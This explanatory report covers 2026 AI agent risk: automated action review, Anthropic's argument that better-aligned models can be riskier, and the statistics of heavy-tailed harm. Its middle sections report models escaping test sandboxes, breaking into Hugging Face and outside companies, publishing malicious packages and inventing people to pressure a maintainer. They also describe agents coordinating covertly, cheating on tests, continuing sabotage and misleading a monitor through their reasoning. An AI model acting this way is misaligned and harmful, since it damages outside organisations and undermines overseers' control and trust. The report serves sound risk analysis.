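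Developers are now replacing human approval with automated checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which OpenAI introduced for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment with limited access to anything outside it. When an action would go beyond the sandbox, a second agent approves or refuses it in the user's place.

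In August, Anthropic made a similar system the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. The system tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Automated review gives agents more autonomy, but it can still be stricter than human review. In Anthropic's own tests, it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

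Even developers who carefully review their agents' code may not check the actions the agents take while writing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code. The amount of autonomy also varied more between developers than between kinds of development work, which suggests that personal habit matters more than the task. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general.

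Official records can overstate how much checking people do. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of one fintech startup, found 71 changes to the main version of the company's code where an agent gave the required approval through a person's account. The platform recorded these approvals exactly as if the account holder had given them.

There is less evidence from outside software development. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organizations let agents act without human sign-off and that only 49 percent can audit every action their agents take. These figures count organizations rather than actions, so they do not show how much work goes unreviewed or how consequential that work is.

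### Inside AI companies

AI companies use their own agents heavily, sometimes with access to the systems that train and run new models. Codex produces 99.8 percent of the text that AI generates within OpenAI each week, and it has become the main AI tool in every department, including legal and finance. Trębacz and colleagues write that automated review makes OpenAI more confident in running long tasks internally without a person watching. At Anthropic, staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same months, so staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

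Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses Mythos Preview, is the clearest public account of permissions inside an AI company. Staff used the model for research, security and training other models, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can do what. The assessment covers six ways the model could contribute to serious harm, including planting hidden flaws in code, corrupting the training data of later models and escaping from the company's control.

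Anthropic concluded that it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" to rule out any of the six, because the model had enough access that its permissions alone would not stop it. Anthropic relied instead on monitoring that might catch an attempt and on evidence that the model was unlikely to make one. It judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models.

Three actions that automated review blocked inside Anthropic illustrate how much the company's agents can access. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full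 administrative control of the cloud account.

The third case suggests that at least one internal agent could try to change who had access to what, although Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls in April. Anthropic does not say which model was involved, or whether another safeguard would have stopped the change. The three cases are evidence of the kinds of actions its agents can attempt, but Anthropic chose them itself and does not report how often such attempts occur.

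## Can a better-behaved model be more dangerous?

A model that misbehaves less often than its predecessors can still be more dangerous if people trust it with riskier work or if its rare failures do more damage. Anthropic made this claim about its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, describes it as Anthropic's best-aligned release so far "by a significant margin", meaning that it came closest to behaving as Anthropic intended. Anthropic still thought the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

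### The mountain guide

Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by comparing the model to a mountain guide. Clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and those guides can take them to more remote places. A careful, experienced guide may therefore put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because the added difficulty can outweigh the guide's extra care.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same may hold for AI models. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad goal or misunderstands a request, especially if it is skilled at breaking into computers. It also tends to choose methods that an average user finds hard to follow, so casual checks catch fewer problems. And because it works well with more autonomy and stronger permissions, people have an incentive to grant both and watch it less closely.

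In the three-factor identity, greater skill raises severity directly, and methods that are hard to follow raise it by making timely detection less likely. Greater trust raises exposure and reach, but people decide how much trust to give. An experienced guide who kept to the novice's routes would be safer than the novice. Anthropic's staff could likewise have kept Mythos Preview to the tasks and permissions of earlier models, but they used it broadly, often with more permissions and less human involvement.

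The claim about oversight is also disputable. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's written reasoning consistently readable, and a better guide to its behavior than the reasoning of earlier models. Reading that reasoning might therefore make the model easier to supervise, even if its commands are harder to understand.

Anthropic's risk assessment from the same month separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. Better behavior lowers the first, while skill at getting around restrictions raises the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful attempts fall from 1 in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 100,000, but their success rate rises from 2 to 40 percent. Successful attempts then double from 2 to 4 per million sessions, not counting any change in how much damage each one does.

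### Fewer reckless actions, but serious ones

Anthropic built a test of reckless behavior for Mythos Preview. The model takes over a half-finished task in a simulated live system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask for guidance. The task is hard to finish without side effects, and destructive steps that nobody authorized would make it easier. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3 percent of the time. In another 0.5 percent of cases it was overcautious and gave up before properly looking for a safe solution. Both figures were lower than those for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview. The test measures how often a model takes destructive actions, but not how severe they are.

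Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before the destructive action and had each model choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose destructive actions less often, although the size of the gap depended heavily on which sessions Anthropic used.

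Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in real use inside the company, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a particular test job, it shut down all similar jobs, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic advised the few outside organizations with access not to use the model where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

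These incidents are the most direct evidence for the mountain guide argument, because Anthropic says even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that incidents became more frequent with Mythos Preview, although its rate of reckless tool use fell. It attributes the increase mostly to wider use of the model, and to a lesser extent to slightly worse behavior in early versions. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Opus 4.6, unless Anthropic means that early versions behaved worse than the final one.

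The incidents show that a model can misbehave less often on a fixed test and still be involved in more incidents in practice, but they do not show how much total harm changed.

Some tests also cast doubt on whether Mythos Preview was better behaved in every respect. An outside group gave models transcripts in which an agent had already begun to sabotage AI safety research on a small scale, and recorded whether the models continued the sabotage. One early version of Mythos Preview did so in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. When they continued, the Mythos Preview versions were also much more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce output that did not match their reasoning. But the group never saw a version start such sabotage on its own, and it may not have tested the final model.

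### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents had acted against real organizations or people during cybersecurity tests. In most of the tests, a model had to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

OpenAI's models carried out the widest break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, in an environment meant to have no internet access. The models got out through flaws in a shared software server. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also used the server to leave each other messages, and began to divide up the work.

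The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 10 and July 13 to look for solutions to their tasks. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained full administrative control of a research computing cluster within OpenAI. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

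The agents gained nothing from much of this effort. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they had read that the test would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do. The consequences for OpenAI itself included quarantining the research model and delaying its largest training runs.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes break-ins by three models. In September, Anthropic added a fourth break-in, from January. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

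In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the library was part of a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command failed, and after more failed attempts to quit, the model broke into an outside organization's system.

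AISI deliberately left internet access open for its test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions between July 25 and July 28. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

| Models | Known reach or damage | What stopped or limited it |
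|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, limited private data | Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI later stopped the tests |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Control of an outside system, one person's information read | The run reached its limit on text processed |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Several hundred rows of a company's data exposed, a user account deleted | The company's system stopped responding |
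| Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | Malicious package run on 15 systems, a security company's database entered | PyPI automatically removed the package within an hour |
| Anthropic research model | One company's application entered | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in AISI's test | No confirmed harm | A maintainer refused the malicious code |

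This is little damage compared with Knight Capital or even PocketOS, but detection was slow in several cases. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. In late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the staff who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were.

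The known damage also grew as investigators looked more closely. Anthropic's July report said that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to the company's data. The September analysis added that in one run the model had deleted a user's account and copied chat histories. Early estimates of severity can therefore be too low, even when the organization making them has a full record of what the agent did.

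### What an average hides

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs where Claude might have reached the internet and found six harmful ones, or about 1 in 23,500. In August it came across tests that the search had missed, including a seventh harmful run. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million.

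The apparent rate fell about 2,900-fold even though the number of known harmful runs rose. It fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, most of them from situations where such a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Claude had not become safer between the searches. Neither figure measures the chance that a model will do harm when it cannot complete its task and can reach real systems.

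To estimate that chance more closely, Anthropic recreated the situation on a simulated internet. The models had to find a flag they could reach only by exceeding the exercise's stated limits. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing a malicious package or breaking into an outside system, 82 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31 and 33 percent of the time.

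These percentages probably overstate the risk. Another AI model ran the simulation and tried to bring out bad behavior. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, its reasoning described the situation as at least partly fake, which was correct. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users create such conditions. Still, the gap between 82 percent and 1 in 69 million is far too large for these problems to explain. A model that almost always behaves well can still behave badly most of the time in one rare kind of situation.

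AISI's figures support the same conclusion. Only 10 of its 122 runs included unauthorized actions. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about a fifth, and the other was a run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, because some agents went beyond the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

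OpenAI found a similar concentration in difficult tasks. Before the Hugging Face break-in, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages during the break-in, 93 percent were from this group. Tests with only solvable tasks would largely have missed the problem.

This concentration can raise the overall rate of harm even if a model's behavior improves in every situation. That rate is the share of sessions that contain a dangerous situation, times the chance that the model does harm in one. Suppose an older model meets such a situation once in a million sessions and does harm 60 percent of the time. A newer model does harm only 30 percent of the time, but because people give it harder tasks, it meets the situation once in 100,000 sessions. Harmful sessions rise fivefold, from 600 to 3,000 per billion,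 even though each model behaves exactly as its test results predict.

### How well the break-ins support the argument

The break-ins show that current models can misbehave in serious ways, but they are weaker evidence that better-behaved models are more dangerous. That argument requires a model that misbehaves less often, but Mythos 5, which caused the incident that worried Anthropic most, did worse overall than Anthropic's other released models when the company recreated the incidents.

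Anthropic thinks it knows part of the reason. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and one version's training included tasks designed to be impossible, which rewarded only accepting failure. Staff found the other version more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. OpenAI likewise found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model.

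A developer can therefore misjudge a model's danger in two ways. The model may misbehave less often but do more harm because it is more skilled, is more widely used or has stronger permissions, as Anthropic argued about Mythos Preview. Or it may only appear to misbehave less often, because the tests leave out the situations in which it behaves badly. Mythos 5 fits the second case better, because Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its rules.

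Skill also played a larger role in what happened at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to get out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, which a much weaker model could not have done. In the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, Claude used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and the internet connection was already open. Those runs stood out for Claude's persistence. The seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company.

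The break-ins may not predict ordinary use, mainly because the testers had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Claude Code's automatic review would probably have stopped two of them, but it would have blocked only 7 percent of the internal research model's actions.

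One result supports Anthropic's earlier concern about oversight. A monitor that reviews Claude's work after the fact flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore make supervision worse when that reasoning is mistaken or biased.

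The models had also been told to attack something, which most users never ask for. This weakens the comparison with ordinary work, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders, and AISI had not told its agents to deceive anyone. Anthropic saw similar behavior in simulated software and data tasks unrelated to hacking. The model could complete those tasks only by probing or breaking through the limits of its environment, and Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 percent of runs.

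The limited damage is only partly reassuring, because in most cases something other than the model's own judgment limited it. In its July report, Anthropic took comfort from the research model that had stopped by itself. When Anthropic later reran that model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped again in only about 5.5 percent of attempts. AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

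Whether newer models do better depends on the test. These are Anthropic's results for eight models:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the recreated hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the permitted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
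| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the permitted environment mostly became rarer. In the hacking exercise, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 improved only on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. They made such attempts more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, although Anthropic warns against ranking the models precisely on these results. In a simplified version of OpenAI's incident, none of the eight models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, while a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs.

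A more capable model does not necessarily misbehave more, as Mythos 5.1 shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two versions of what was then its most capable model. Yet Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its permitted environment in the coding test, and it had the lowest average score for biased reasoning among the 11 models Anthropic compared.

### Anthropic's changing assessment

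Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents twice in about six weeks. On July 30 it considered them closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two problems with the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

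In its September assessment, Anthropic went further, calling the incidents serious cases of misalignment and saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. By then it had rerun parts of the incidents, including with evidence that made the targets look more real. Mythos 5's behavior changed little until that evidence was unmistakable. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate separately.

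Anthropic also raised its overall risk rating. In April it judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low, though higher than before Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic (2026) gave Mythos 5 the same "very low" rating. In mid-August it raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment. Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

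The change seems to come more from severity than from a new kind of misbehavior. Anthropic had already described biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. It wrote in September that the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, they show the direction of that change but not its size.

Axios also reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than its Mythos models. Withholding a model reduces the public's exposure to it but doesn't remove the danger of using it internally. The models in the 2026 incidents were all running in tests, some before release, and AISI concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public ones.

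## Why can a count of incidents mislead when harm is heavy-tailed?

A count of incidents gives a $100 mistake the same weight as Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million. This matters little when all incidents cause about the same harm, because total harm rises and falls with the count. But when a few incidents cause most of the harm, a company can have a thousand incidents without having one of that severity.

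Total harm in a year is a sum:

total harm = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The number of incidents, N, and the severity of each incident, X, are both random. If severity does not depend on how many incidents occur, the expected total severity is the expected number of incidents times the average severity, as in the three-factor identity.

Banks use this model for operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures. Nagaraj and Lee think it suits agents better than the formula for loan losses, because harmful actions by agents are rare and severe and lack a stable base rate. A count measures only N, the number of incidents, so its usefulness depends on how the severities are distributed.

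### The Pareto distribution

If severity follows a Pareto distribution with minimum loss m and tail exponent α, the chance that a loss exceeds any amount x above m is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Suppose α is 1.1 and the minimum loss is $100. A loss ten times larger is then 10^1.1, or about 12.6, times rarer, whether we compare $1,000 with $10,000 or $1 million with $10 million.

Thin-tailed distributions fall off much faster. One standard example is the exponential distribution, which describes the waiting time for a random event such as a radioactive decay. Here are the two side by side, each with an average loss of $1,100:

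| Chance that a loss exceeds | Exponential | Pareto, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $11,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 180 |
| $110,000 | less than 1 in 10^43 | 1 in 2,200 |

The average of a Pareto distribution comes from adding up the chance of exceeding each dollar amount. Every loss exceeds the amounts below m, which contributes m. The amounts above m contribute m/(α − 1). Together they give

average severity = αm/(α − 1)

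With α at 1.1, the average loss is 11m, or $1,100, but only about 7 percent of incidents (11^(−1.1)) exceed it. The median loss is $188, so an engineer who estimated the average from a typical incident would put it at about a sixth of its true value.

If α is 1 or less, the distribution's average is infinite. Newman explains in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that any finite set of data still has a finite average, but the averages of different sets vary enormously because a set occasionally includes a gigantic value. The average of past losses is therefore no guide to the next set of losses.

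Newman also estimated exponents of about 0.8 for the intensity of wars and 1.1 for the fortunes of the richest Americans, on the scale used here (his exponents are larger by 1). An exponent of 1.1 is therefore plausible, but these estimates don't show whether losses from agents follow such a distribution.

### How much harm comes from rare events

Losses above any threshold x also follow a Pareto distribution, with the same α but with x as the minimum, so they average αx/(α − 1). The share of expected harm that comes from losses above x is this average times the chance of exceeding x, divided by the overall average. This share simplifies to (m/x)^(α − 1).

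The loss that only 1 in n incidents exceeds is m × n^(1/α). Putting that in place of x gives

share of expected harm from events rarer than 1 in n = n^(−(α − 1)/α)

| Distribution of severity | Incidents that cost less than the average | Harm from events rarer than 1 in 1,000 | Harm from events rarer than 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 63% | 0.8% | 0.0015% |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 70% | 1% | 0.01% |
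| Pareto, α = 2 | 75% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 81% | 10% | 1% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 93% | 53% | 28% |

With α at 1.1 and a minimum loss of $100, only 1 in 1,000 incidents costs more than about $53,400. A company that has had 1,000 incidents has a 37 percent chance of having seen none that large. If it hasn't, its losses will average about $510 per incident, less than half the expected $1,100.

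When harm is heavy-tailed, the average stabilizes slowly as more data are collected. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) calculated how many observations an average needs to be as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. For one-sided distributions with a tail exponent of 1.5, it needs 737. The number rises to about 1.9 million at an exponent of 1.25 and to 186 trillion at 1.125. Taleb used distributions that differ from the Pareto for small losses but have the same kind of tail.

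In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo repeats Taleb's rule of thumb that forecasters should treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as practically unpredictable. That seems too strict for estimating average harm. At 2.5, events rarer than 1 in 1,000 account for only 1.6 percent of expected harm, so a company that had never seen one would not be far wrong about its average.

Real losses also have an upper limit, which the Pareto distribution lacks. If no incident in the example could cost more than $1 million, the average would fall from $1,100 to about $700, and the share of total losses from the costliest 1 in 1,000 incidents would fall from 53 to 27 percent. With a limit of $1 billion, the average would be about $900 and the share 43 percent. A low limit therefore reduces the problem, but the problem exists even without impossibly large losses.

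### Fewer incidents, more large ones

Suppose that incidents become five times rarer in a year while each becomes ten times as costly, so that m rises from $100 to $1,000. With α still at 1.1, the expected numbers are:

| Incidents per year that cost more than | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| $1,000 | 794 | 2,000 |
| $10,000 | 63 | 159 |
| $100,000 | 5 | 13 |
| $1 million | 0.4 | 1 |
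| Expected total harm | $11 million | $22 million |

Expected harm doubles even though the number of incidents falls by 80 percent. Incidents that cost more than any given threshold of $1,000 or higher become about 2.5 times as common (10^1.1/5). Those that cost more than $1 million go from one every two and a half years to one a year.

Growing severity is enough to make the count misleading, even without a very heavy tail. With α at 2, the same changes would make million-dollar incidents 20 times as common, although they would still occur only once in 500 years. A heavy tail makes the mistake harder to notice because so much of the harm comes from events that may not happen for years.

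A heavier tail can also increase the number of large incidents while expected harm falls. Suppose the minimum loss stays at $100 and incidents again fall from 10,000 to 2,000 a year, but α falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Expected harm drops from $3 million to $2.2 million a year, but incidents causing at least $1 million in losses go from once a century to once every 13 years.

Whether that is an improvement depends on who bears the losses. A large company might prefer the lower total, while a small one might not survive the larger incident. Insurers would also have to adjust. Trout and colleagues point out that more variable losses require much more capital, even when the expected loss stays the same.

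### Why record losses keep rising

More incidents tend to produce a larger record loss even if severity stays the same, and the Pareto distribution shows how much larger. In n incidents, the expected number above x is n(m/x)^α. The typical record is roughly the size at which this number equals one:

typical record = m × n^(1/α)

With α at 1.1, the largest loss is typically about eight times larger when there are ten times as many incidents. With an exponential distribution, going from 1,000 incidents to 10,000 raises the typical largest loss by only a third, from 6.9 to 9.2 times the average loss.

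Trout and colleagues' index of AI incidents roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025. If α were 1.1, the increase in incidents alone would make the largest loss in a year about 3.5 times as large. A researcher could test whether severity also grew by drawing equal numbers of incidents from each year and comparing the largest losses.

Even that comparison would be weak, because luck has a large effect on records. Suppose the number of incidents and the distribution of severity stay the same from year to year. With α at 1.1, the yearly record that is exceeded in one year in ten is more than 16 times as large as the one that is exceeded in nine years in ten. A new record while counts are falling is better evidence of growing severity than a record during a boom, but it is still a single event.

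The same formula shows why very heavy tails are a problem for insurers. If α is below 1, the typical largest loss grows faster than the number of incidents. With α at 0.9, an insurer that sold ten times as many policies would collect ten times the premiums, but its largest loss would typically be about 13 times as big. Trout and colleagues warn that diversification, the usual way to make insurance safer, stops working once tails are heavy enough for one loss to be far larger than all the others.

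### The rule of three

An organization that has never seen a disaster can still estimate how common disasters might be. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of seeing none solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 1,000 sessions without a disaster, the 95 percent upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3 in 1,000.

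Doctors use the rule to judge operations and drugs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published reports on keyhole surgery. No patient in those reports had died or lost a limb because a surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse than the four break-ins it already knew about. By the rule of three, the rate of anything worse is at most about 1 in 160 million transcripts. The rule applies only when no events are observed, so it does not cover break-ins as severe as the known ones, which occurred in seven of the runs searched. The corresponding limit for those is about 13 in 481 million, or 1 in 37 million.

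These limits apply only to frequency, not to harm. At a rate of 1 in 160 million, a billion sessions would contain about six of the worse events. They would add about 6 cents to the expected harm of every session if each cost $10 million, and about $6 if each cost $1 billion. The absence of such events from the transcripts fits both figures equally well.

The limit of 1 in 160 million also depends on several assumptions:

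- The search missed nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was. Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged. Harm that left no such signs could have escaped notice. If the search would catch only half of the worse events, the limit doubles to 1 in 80 million.
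- The transcripts are independent. All four known incidents came from one company's exercises, and four of the seven runs attacked the same target. If transcripts came in batches of 1,000 that always turned out alike, 481 million of them would amount to 481,000 trials, and the limit would be 1 in 160,000.
- The mix of situations is relevant. Many transcripts gave Claude little opportunity to do serious harm. For the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search, where Claude might have reached the internet, the limit is 1 in 47,000.
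- Future use resembles past use. The transcripts came largely from tests and training, and the rate in ordinary use, with the usual safeguards on, may be lower. A more capable model with broader permissions could have a higher one.

The rule of three can also make a danger look far too large. It gives the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the most likely rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares two dyes that radiologists inject before scans. The old dye caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one caused none in its first 167 patients, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent, 12 times the old dye's rate.

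Few doctors would expect the new dye to be that dangerous. Winkler and colleagues therefore started from the old dye's rate, allowed for much uncertainty, and updated on the 167 patients. They estimated the new risk at 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance it was below 0.11 percent. The result depends on how similar the two dyes are. An AI developer could likewise start from an earlier model's record, but that would be riskier if the new model had different skills or permissions.

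A deliberately pessimistic estimate can even make people less careful. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she was ill was 1.8 percent using the rule of three's upper limit for the false alarm rate, but 5.3 percent using the authors' best estimate of that rate. An operator who overestimates how often a safety monitor raises false alarms could likewise dismiss a real one.

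Drug regulators have met a related problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance uses the rule of three, which gives an upper limit, to assign a frequency to side effects first seen after a drug went on sale. If the original trials were small, this can make a very rare side effect look common. An AI developer should therefore publish the upper limit alongside its best estimate and explain where the estimate comes from.

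### What to report beside the count

Taleb uses plane crashes to explain when counting incidents is useful. An ordinary crash kills at most a few hundred people, so airlines can manage the risk by making crashes rarer. If a single crash could kill everyone who had ever flown, the number of crashes would matter much less than how many people one crash could kill.

A loss-frequency curve, which gives the number of incidents per year above each size, is a useful addition to the count. The two columns of the earlier table give two such curves, from $100 to $1 million, and show that small incidents became rarer and large ones more common. When both axes are logarithmic, a Pareto tail appears as a straight line, and a smaller α gives a gentler slope. If severity grows while α stays the same, the line moves to the right without changing its slope.

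Such a curve needs to be read alongside a record of how much work the systems did, since twice as many large losses may reflect twice as much work. It also works for harms that aren't measured in money, with separate curves for records exposed and hours of outage.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in a set percentage of the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent. Value at risk, a more common measure, gives only the loss at which that worst 1 percent begins. For a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk. In the example with α at 1.1, the worst 1 percent of incidents begins at about $6,600 but averages about $72,000. With an exponential distribution, the average for the worst 1 percent would be only about 1.2 times value at risk.

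Nagaraj and Lee found a similar gap when they simulated 500,000 sessions with customer-service agents. Value at risk was about $17,000 and expected shortfall about $166,000. When they added controls, value at risk fell below their chosen limit of $2,500, but expected shortfall never did. The controls made irreversible transfers rarer but not smaller, and each still cost around $80,000. Nagaraj and Lee invented the inputs, so the dollar figures don't apply to real agents, but the simulation shows how a company could meet a target for value at risk and still face a large average loss in its worst cases.

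Expected shortfall is hard to estimate from a short record, because the worst 1 percent of 1,000 incidents is only ten. If the record in the Pareto example contained no loss above $53,400, the company would typically estimate an expected shortfall of about $14,000, a fifth of the true figure. A range of estimates under several plausible values of α would show this uncertainty better than a single number. If α could be 1 or less, the range has no upper end unless losses have a ceiling.

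Many incident databases record only grades of severity, such as low or high. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) adapts the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, to such data. The ordinary Gini index is 0 when all incidents are equally harmful and approaches 1 when a few cause nearly all the harm. In an incident repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Giudici and colleagues found the strongest concentration within environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms.

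A Gini index measures how unequal incidents are in size, so it can help show which kinds of harm a plain count represents worst. But it cannot replace a measure of size, because the ordinary Gini index would not change if every loss became ten times larger.

### When counts are informative

Incident counts track total harm well when severity has a thin tail. With 1,000 expected incidents a year and exponentially distributed severity, the standard deviation of total harm is about 4.5 percent of the average. A large drop in the count then nearly always means a drop in harm, provided the average severity has not changed. If severity instead follows a Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less, the standard deviation of total harm is infinite.

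It is hard to be sure that a tail is thin. Taleb points out that a long period without large losses cannot rule out a heavy tail, though one enormous loss can rule out a thin one. He makes an exception for processes that people understand very well. An agent that can spend only from an account holding $2,000 is close to such a case, because the balance limits the direct loss regardless of past data.

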